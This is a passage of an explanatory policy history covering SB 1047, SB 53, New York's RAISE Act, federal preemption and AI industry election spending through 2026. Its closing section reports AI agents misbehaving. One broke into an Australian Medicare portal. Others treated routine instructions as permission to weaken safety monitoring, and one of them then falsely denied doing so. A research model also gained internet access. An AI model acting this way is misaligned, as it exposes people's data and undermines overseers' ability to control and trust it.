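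The trade group Chamber of Progress also used the censorship frame. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* calls the bill a "prior restraint" on code, the same argument Daniel Bernstein's lawyers had made against the export controls on encryption.

Some critics came from outside the big companies. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs", though her own start-up had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, pointed out that nobody yet had standard tests for whether a model could cause a catastrophe, so the state would judge developers against guidance that did not exist (Lofgren, 2024). She thought the bill neglected existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also expected bigger companies to stop releasing the large models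 that small companies were building on because they could not afford to train their own.

Eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom for a veto on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, announced her opposition the next day. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, Pelosi cited Li and the House members, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the number of famous names suggests.

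### The supporters and Anthropic

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the bill. So did Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building models large enough for the bill to cover. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, argued that the large developers had already promised the White House to test their models, and that a law would hold them to the promise if their leaders changed or competition increased.

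Supporters also argued that the bill created little new liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that state law already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, so the victims of an AI disaster could sue without SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts usually bar negligence claims over software. But the ruling it quoted concerned "pure economic loss", which does not include deaths or the destruction of power stations.

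The supporters' argument was awkward for them too, because there would be little reason to pass a bill that only restated existing duties. According to Kohler and Klaus (2024) in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, the bill would have given the state a new power to act against a company that refused to test its models, instead of leaving victims to sue afterwards.

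On 23 July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support SB 1047 only with changes (Anthropic, 2024). It agreed that catastrophic misuse was a serious danger and that companies had too little incentive to prevent it. But it objected that the bill would let the state punish a company for having the wrong precautions before anyone knew which ones worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it.

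Anthropic proposed that the state require each developer to publish a protocol, punish lies about it, and hold the developer liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. It also asked legislators to abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to remove the references to perjury, and to allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

### Four claims and the text at the time

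Opponents often claimed, falsely, that developers would have to prove their models safe in every possible use. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which compares such claims with the drafts, quotes a group of Caltech researchers who rightly called this "virtually impossible". The draft reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), instead required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks. Its definition said that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Andreessen Horowitz fairly complained that the definition explained only what the phrase did not mean.

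Critics had better grounds for objecting to an earlier draft, which exempted a developer from most duties if it could determine, before training, that the model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", since nobody can test a model that does not exist. The exemption was optional, so the Chamber went too far when it concluded that developers could not train large models at all. Still, the committee found the provision confusing and removed it in June.

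Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The draft did require a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. But perjury means wilfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, but suggested that officers might be prosecuted for leaving out a remote danger. That does not follow if they honestly thought it remote. It argued more persuasively that officers would have to swear to estimates of risk, and that cautious lawyers would tell them to list every danger imaginable, which would make the statements useless.

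The text on the shutdown duty, or "kill switch", really was unclear. The early June version required a developer to be able to stop a model on machines controlled by the developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster". An exception, apparently meant for open models, depended on how the licence had been granted. Given the words about cluster operators, Brookings overstates the point when it writes that the early versions unambiguously required the developer to control the model.

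An amendment of 20 June then listed "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Li and Andreessen Horowitz read the first item as including models that other people had already downloaded. Supporters could answer that the bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the amendment included it only if the developer controlled it. Both readings were possible, so Wiener was wrong to write on 1 July that the amendment had made the point "crystal clear".

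Two other objections to the shutdown duty were weaker. Andreessen Horowitz compared the duty to an encryption backdoor that hackers could exploit, but the committee had explained that a developer could build a shutdown switch into the hardware instead of the model. Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. Yet companies that use a model over the internet, as OpenAI's customers do, already accept that risk.

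Developers of open models had a more serious problem with liability. They stayed responsible for copies that other people fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning exceeded a limit set at nearly a third of the computing that made the original a covered model. The committee doubted that this could work. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behaviour. Someone could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of the allowed computing, and the original developer would still be responsible. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill gave companies a reason to hesitate before releasing the largest open models, although it did not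 ban them.

Brookings thinks the most widespread misrepresentation was that the bill applied directly to start-ups, small businesses and academics. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million. But raising that much is different from spending it on computing for one model, and a company that did so would be a start-up only in the sense of being new. Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This was true in early August, when the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost. But the rule covered only fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, and by Andreessen Horowitz's own count only about three existing models had used that many in their entire training.

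The firm's argument about the future was better. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of calculations covers smaller companies each year. The $100 million minimum prevented this for new models, but fine-tuned models had no such protection. If 10^26 calculations cost $100 million, the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 costs $30 million to reach. If prices fell by 90%, a start-up that spent $3 million on fine-tuning could become responsible for the safety of the whole model.

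Wiener also misdescribed his bill. He told the two investment firms that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but the committee's analysis had also listed imminent threats as grounds for a lawsuit, and Anthropic read the draft as allowing large penalties even if no harm had occurred. He wrote that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text contained no such condition, and the final version's definition of a developer does not mention California.

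### What changed in August

The appropriations committee approved a heavily amended bill on 15 August. The main changes were these:

| Provision | Draft before August | Final text | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | A misreading and a real vagueness |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Civil liability | Mostly a misreading |
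| Penalties | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | A substantive objection |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Existing agency with a nine-member board | A substantive objection |
| Shutdown | "A covered model" | "A covered model controlled by a developer" | Unclear text |
| Minimum cost for fine-tuning | None | $10 million | A gap in the text |

Brookings thinks the false claim about proving safety probably helped to get the "reasonable assurance" standard replaced with "reasonable care". The new standard was less demanding, but courts have applied it for centuries, so developers could better predict what it meant. Removing the perjury clause probably changed little, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges. Anthropic had also asked for its removal, arguing that the bill did not need it.

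The limit on enforcement before harm weakened the bill most, and it addressed Anthropic's substantive objection. Legislators thus made a major concession to a technical argument about immature science and only a minor one to the most alarming claim, about prison. Under the final text, the attorney general could still ask a court for an order to stop a violation, a power Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". Brookings therefore overstates the change when it says that the attorney general could no longer sue until critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

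The evidence that Anthropic influenced this bill is stronger than the evidence that OpenAI influenced the AI Act. Anthropic published a list of requests, and legislators adopted many of them about three weeks later. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Legislators had not agreed to extend the reporting deadline or remove the checks on cloud customers. Some change was probably coming anyway, since Wiener had promised in June to work with another committee to restructure enforcement.

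Anthropic now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It welcomed the requirement for protocols "whose details are up to" the companies. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom eventually signed, it criticized SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

The amendments did not satisfy the other opponents. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that legislators had added flexibility and clarity, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". They mainly objected to regulating hypothetical dangers during development, which rewording the perjury or shutdown clauses could not resolve.

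### Three polls on one bill

Campaigners on both sides commissioned polls, and the results differed enormously.

| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 9 July | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 28% | 46% | 26% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 62% | 25% | About 13% |

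The AI Policy Institute is a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation. Its July survey question, given in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), described a law requiring companies to "conduct safety tests" and making them liable if their models caused "catastrophic harm" and they had not taken "appropriate precautions". Respondents then read both sides' arguments, including the opponents' warnings about red tape and companies leaving the state.

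The Chamber's pollster described the bill differently. In one question reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents read that "small startup companies" might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such regulations might drive away investment and jobs. They read nothing about safety tests or catastrophes, and no argument for the bill. An earlier question had told them that AI could bring California up to 11 million jobs.

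The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language. The bill did include fines, but it capped the fine for a first violation at a tenth of the training cost. To face a fine of tens of millions of dollars, a company would have had to spend at least $100 million on computing for a single model, which no small start-up does.

The September poll came closest to a fair test. After people criticised its earlier questions, the Institute wrote new ones with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the new wording, in which opponents argued that the bill could cause "centralization of power within the AI industry" by harming open-source AI, while supporters again warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons.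 Opposition was 5 points higher than in July, and support was 3 points higher.

Wording best explains the Chamber's result, though nobody randomly assigned the questions. Timing is a weak explanation because the Institute also found 65 percent support in early August and 70 percent later that month, so opinion would have had to fall sharply and recover within weeks. The samples do not explain the result well either, since the Chamber and the September poll both surveyed likely voters. The Institute's July question had also mentioned companies leaving the state, so that argument alone did not turn people against the bill. The Chamber's result seems to have depended on leaving out the case for the bill and describing its targets as small.

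The polls also gave different results on who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent preferred the federal government and 25 percent the state. In the September poll, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. Many people had not thought much about either question. In the July poll, 47 percent said that a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, so legislators had little reason to fear the public over the bill. Politico's California newsletter published the Chamber's figures just before the final votes, and the Assembly still passed the bill.

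### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted part of the innovation frame. He noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". But he gave more space to the safety argument that a law for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

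Newsom's objection that the bill covered too few developers contradicts Andreessen Horowitz's objection that it covered too many and would burden start-ups. In his veto message, Newsom did not repeat the claims about prison, proof of safety and kill switches, or mention China or the threat that companies would leave.

He did share one position with the companies, that the state should regulate uses of AI instead of the models. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a "high-risk" setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. The Chamber of Commerce had made the same argument in Sacramento, as Mistral and three governments had in Brussels. The argument suits software that screens job applicants, because its danger depends on how an employer uses it. It applies less well to a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because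 that danger exists whatever business the developer's customers are in. Zvi, who supported the bill, also disputes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the duties were strict, since most of them amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

Newsom also disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and with the argument, close to OpenAI's position, that California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to be based on evidence.

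Newsom's demand for evidence resembles Lofgren's letter of 7 August. She supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and he later used the same words about federal guidance. She and her colleagues had written to him directly in the meantime, so his staff may well have borrowed the phrase. That would show that they read her argument, but not that it caused the veto, because a governor who had already chosen to veto the bill would also need reasons to give.

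Newsom may not have needed persuading. In May, before most of the campaign against the bill, he had warned publicly that overregulating AI could put California in a perilous position. At a conference less than two weeks before the veto, he spoke about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers, a concern he left out of his veto message. So the message does not include every opposing argument he believed.

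Access and party politics may also explain Newsom's veto. According to The American Prospect, Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, the lobbyist whose birthday dinner Newsom attended in 2020 in breach of the state's pandemic rules, and Y Combinator hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor. Pelosi's opposition made it easier for a Democrat to reject a bill that most Democratic legislators had supported. Her household held shares in Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* repeats speculation that she saw Wiener as her daughter's rival to succeed her in Congress. Neither the shareholdings nor the speculation shows why she opposed the bill, or that she changed Newsom's mind.

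Newsom also had an economic motive apart from any lobbying, because the 32 leading AI companies he counted in California pay taxes and employ people there. No public record of his private discussions shows how much weight he gave any of this.

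## The fight over state AI laws in the United States, 2025 and 2026

Newsom did not mention China when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Within six months, big AI companies were opposing such state laws mainly by citing competition with China and complaining that fifty states were producing a "patchwork" of rules. President Trump accepted both arguments. Congress twice refused to block state AI laws, and California and New York passed new ones. Industry investors and executives then spent tens of millions of dollars on the congressional elections of November 2026, some of it on opposing sides.

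### What companies asked of the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. TechTarget reports that it wanted ideas for supporting American dominance of AI without excessive regulation, and that it received more than 8,700 submissions. Any company that answered the question as asked had to write about foreign rivals, and could cite DeepSeek's R1, released a few weeks earlier, as an example.

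OpenAI used the race frame for almost everything it wanted, including new energy infrastructure and more government use of AI. On copyright, it argued that China would probably ignore other countries' rules, so limits on training data would hold back only American developers. It complained about 781 state bills but asked the federal government to override only state rules "that focus on frontier model security", meaning the security of the most capable models. Its one example was SB 1047. Only companies that joined a voluntary federal programme would be protected from those rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

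Google asked the government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Anthropic also framed AI as a race, but to argue for tighter limits on chip exports and for government testing of models, and it did not ask for preemption. The White House published its plan, *Winning the AI Race*, on 23 July 2025.

| Request | Who made it | In the Action Plan? |
|---|---|---|
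| Override state laws on frontier AI | OpenAI, Google | No, but agencies would weigh a state's AI rules when awarding AI money |
| Protect training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google | No |
| Test models for national security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, in partnership with developers |
| Check foreign models for back doors | OpenAI | Yes |
| Speed up energy and data centre projects | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Yes |
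| Tighten controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Partly, through better enforcement |

Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025) quotes the half of the plan's sentence on state laws that would keep federal AI money from states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* includes the other half, which said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws. OpenAI and Google had asked for preemption but got a threat to withhold funding. Nobody defined "burdensome" or "prudent", so the force of that threat depended on how officials later interpreted those words.

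The companies did best where the administration had already announced what it wanted, as with data centres. OpenAI's clearest claim to have influenced the text concerns a small point. It had suggested checking foreign models "for the potential for back doors or malign influence", and the plan gave that job to a centre in the Commerce Department in very similar terms. But DeepSeek had already worried officials in several countries, so the idea may not have come from OpenAI. In October OpenAI (2025) told the White House that it was pleased the plan recognised how much American leadership depended on chips, data, talent and energy.

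### The case for a single national rule

The argument for one national rule is strongest for the largest models. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If two states demand different precautions, the developer has to satisfy both for all its customers, so the stricter state in effect decides for people who can't vote there. The export controls on encryption had a similar effect on buyers inside the United States. Federal agencies also have knowledge that states lack. For example, judging whether a model gives real help to someone building a chemical weapon depends partly on classified information, which OpenAI wanted the government to share with developers. A small firm also pays nearly as much as a large one to find out what each state's law requires.

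All of this supports having a national rule, but not removing state rules before one exists. OpenAI's federal scheme was voluntary, so a company could have received protection from state law without accepting any binding duty. The count of 781 bills was also weak evidence of a patchwork, since most bills fail. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) claimed that preemption could eliminate them all "instantly", but that would be true only of a much broader measure than OpenAI had proposed.

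The patchwork of state laws was most serious in areas that OpenAI's proposal left alone. Laws on hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots apply to many more companies than laws on frontier models, and their definitions of AI vary by state. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems worried so many employers and software firms that the state legislature postponed it before it took effect. An honest argument for national uniformity would have started with those laws, but that would have meant opposing the many voters and legislators who liked them.

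### The ban that the Senate removed

In May 2025, while officials were drafting the plan, House Republicans went much further than OpenAI had and passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans led by Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money so it could stay in a budget bill. Cruz and other supporters said the country could not beat China with fifty sets of rules.

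Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing the ban. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who had co-written the Kids Online Safety Act, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and proposed deleting the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban. After Blackburn abandoned the compromise, the ban's supporters could see that they would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* credits the defeat to campaigners for states' rights and children's online safety, who argued that the ban would hurt consumers. Few senators disputed that China was a serious rival, but Republicans found these campaigners' two causes at least as attractive as the argument about racing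 China. Children's online safety had already helped the Kids Online Safety Act pass the Senate.

Delay and division in Congress had helped the companies in the fights over encryption, piracy and children's safety, but worked against them this time because preemption needs a new law. House leaders tried again in December 2025, seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed. NOTUS attributes both failures to bipartisan opposition. The narrower protection that OpenAI had described, for frontier developers who joined a federal programme, never came to a vote.

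### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months after the Senate vote. Scott Wiener had based the bill on advice from an expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on companies that earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

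SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no mandatory outside audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. It is close to what Anthropic had proposed in place of SB 1047, but it doesn't make developers liable when a poor safety protocol contributes to a catastrophe. Trade groups still opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or signed the EU's code of practice. The final law moved slightly in that direction by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

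The innovation frame therefore helped make California's law, SB 53, lighter, but it did not persuade the state to leave the subject to the federal government. OpenAI's claim that state laws burden only Americans is correct for DeepSeek, the company OpenAI had in mind, because DeepSeek trained R1 with far less computing than SB 53's threshold. But the law mainly requires companies to publish and follow the sort of safety document that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already published, and that seems unlikely to lose them a lead over China.

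New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it. In December she proposed replacing most of its text with that of California's law, then settled on a compromise with the sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. She signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it in 2026.

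| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June | RAISE Act as agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage, beyond computing | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing | Revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
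| Maximum penalty, repeat violation | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but they lost the ban on release, and the maximum penalty was cut by nine-tenths. Hochul's announcement praised the law as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. The patchwork argument seems to have changed the law's contents, since the simplest way for a governor to answer a complaint about conflicting rules was to copy California's. The companies had wanted fewer state laws, but they did get a milder one. Hochul had also heard from technology firms that disliked the bill for other reasons. Copying California pleased them too, so her concern for uniformity may have been partly a way to justify concessions to them.

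### The executive order on preemption

On 11 December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed, Trump issued an executive order that did some of what Congress had refused to do. It used both of the industry's arguments, that the United States was in a race and that fifty regulatory regimes made compliance harder. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI.

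Such an order cannot cancel a state law, as OpenAI's footnote had pointed out in March; only Congress or a court can. The exception for child safety looks like a concession to the coalition that had won in July. The president fully accepted the race frame, but it is doubtful that companies persuaded him. His order on "global dominance" came before their submissions, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist who already opposed most regulation.

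Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also urged Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia then ran for the state Senate, attacking the AI industry's campaign money. He won and said he would keep working on AI policy.

Federal oversight stayed voluntary. A planned executive order on AI safety did not go ahead in 2026, and Mondaq described federal regulation of AI safety as on "indefinite hold". Techdirt quotes an Axios report on a White House framework under which developers could choose to submit new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. It resembles the voluntary partnership that OpenAI proposed in March 2025, but without the protection from state laws that OpenAI wanted in exchange.

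### Two networks of super PACs

After failing to get preemption from one Congress, parts of the industry tried to influence who would sit in the next. They used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard, started in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it would spend $100 million supporting friendly politicians in both parties and opposing others. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million.

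Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while so much money went to opponents of regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also ruled out spending its money on elections. The gift can still help campaigns, because covering a nonprofit's other costs frees more of its supporters' money for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

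Press reports give very different totals for this spending, mostly because they count different things. The largest total is in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Others appear in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
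|---|---|---|
| $250 million | White | Spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries together |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors |
| Over $140 million | Axios | What Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April 2026 |
| $79 million | Sataua | Spending by AI super PACs of both camps on 68 congressional seats |
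| $75.1 million | Citation Needed | Money raised by Leading the Future, as disclosed to regulators |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by the two main networks on primaries only |

The widest gap is between the $140 million that Leading the Future announced and the $75 million in public records. The $75 million consists of $50.3 million that the group received by the end of 2025, according to its own filing, and another $25 million that Axios reports for the first quarter of 2026. The rest of the $140 million may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, or donors may not yet have paid what they pledged, but nobody outside the network can check.

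### What the midterms tested

The largest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House, in which Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the support at $19 million because it includes other groups that favour AI safety rules. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent. The result was not a clear success for Leading the Future, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised on election night not to take his "cues" from either company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and told Axios, "I think they know they were not responsible for it."

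In other primaries, 25 of Leading the Future's first 28 candidates won, with two results still to come, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First's only loss was with Bores. A committee can get such a record by choosing candidates who are going to win anyway. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which earns goodwill and makes the next threat more believable.

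The November general election was harder for Leading the Future. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, writes that the group spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Its largest spending in a competitive race was for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, on whom two linked committees spent $4.8 million. (White's figure of nearly $4.1 million, published the morning after the vote, probably omits late filings.) Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The Republicans the network backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

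These defeats are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because Democrats won control of Congress that night. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) shows that this hurt Republican spending of every kind. The committee that spent the most on the general election, a Republican Senate fund, spent 3 percent of its $345 million on winners, while the main Democratic Senate fund spent 100 percent of its money on winners. Across all groups the figure was 44 percent. Public First also lost with Republicans. In Florida it spent $857,000 on Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. A candidate's party predicts these results better than which AI group supported the candidate. The heavy losses in White's article are mainly losses of cryptocurrency money, since $64 million came from that industry and went to a single Senate race in Ohio.

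Voters' anger about data centres is another explanation. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that it helped Democrats in important races, and Stan notes that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The anger probably hurt candidates backed by AI money, but it was about electricity bills and land, which have little to do with who should regulate models.

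The elections were a poor test of the industry's arguments because the advertisements often left them out. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from Leading the Future's Republican arm that promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". It did not mention AI, and it used the race frame only in a reference to technology investment that would "defeat China". In Kansas, another group with AI money, Alliance for a Better Future, did warn voters that left-wing politicians would regulate AI for their own benefit. Its candidate lost, but it was a bad year for his party.

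The super PACs may have spent mainly to influence politicians rather than voters. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that they were really "sending a message to other candidates" who might support or oppose stricter rules. The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 and made many members of Congress afraid to oppose that industry. If AI money works the same way, it influences legislators through fear, and the wording of the argument hardly matters. The effect would also be very hard to detect, because a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no record. Sam Altman, however, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

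### Whether the safety frame is also a strategy

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic, which had supported state AI laws, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted companies earning less than $500 million a year, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. The law does contain that exemption. A company that wanted to burden small rivals with paperwork would not have chosen it, but supporting the law could still give Anthropic a reputation for caution that helps it sell to banks and governments.

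In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make nearly the opposite charge, that AI companies use safety work to fend off binding rules. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the makers of file-sharing software had designed it to escape copyright law. Wu distinguished such avoidance from attempts to change the law, which he associated mainly with lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical work can change the law too.

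Yew and Judge's main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies promise to add certain safeguards if a test shows a certain ability, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise. When legislators propose to make such precautions compulsory, the companies answer that the science of testing is too "nascent". Anthropic wrote in its letter about SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had also used the word "nascent" in 2023. Developers then pay for research to improve the tests, which makes their voluntary system look more scientific and gives legislators another reason to wait. Yew and Judge also cite open-source models. Google sought an exemption for them from the EU's AI Act, arguing that they are vital to innovation, and the final Act includes one.

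The two statements about testing can both be true, because a test can be good enough to warn a developer about its own model and still be a bad basis for fines. In its letter, Anthropic also proposed a binding liability rule, which does not depend on mature tests. But AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that much of the industry welcomed the federal government's voluntary safety institute and then fought SB 1047 "with all their might". Yew and Judge would predict this pattern.

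Yew and Judge describe what a practice can do to regulation, and they offer examples rather than a measurement of how often it works. They do not claim that the tools fail to protect anyone, or that companies adopt them in bad faith. SB 53 is a useful case for them because it turned the companies' voluntary documents into legal duties. Sceptics can say that the state accepted a standard the companies had written for themselves, while supporters can say that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now face a penalty for breaking promises they could once have dropped at will. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on whether the state ever punishes a company for breaking its own framework.

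Anthropic's spending is better evidence of its sincerity than its statements are. A firm that wanted only the appearance of regulation would have had little reason to fund a campaign against preemption, which most of its competitors wanted and the White House was demanding. The spending does not show that the rules Anthropic favours are the right ones.

### The incidents of 2026 and the bills in Congress

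For most of this dispute, opponents of regulation could call catastrophic or uncontrolled AI behaviour hypothetical, as Zoe Lofgren had in 2024, because it was still a prediction. That became harder in 2026. By 16 October, according to Fortune's count that month, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In June one of these agents broke into an Australian government portal holding Medicare data. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring and one agent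 had then falsely denied it.

OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the measures the company took afterwards, such as a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. These steps are serious but voluntary, so they are consistent with both Yew and Judge's account and the company's.

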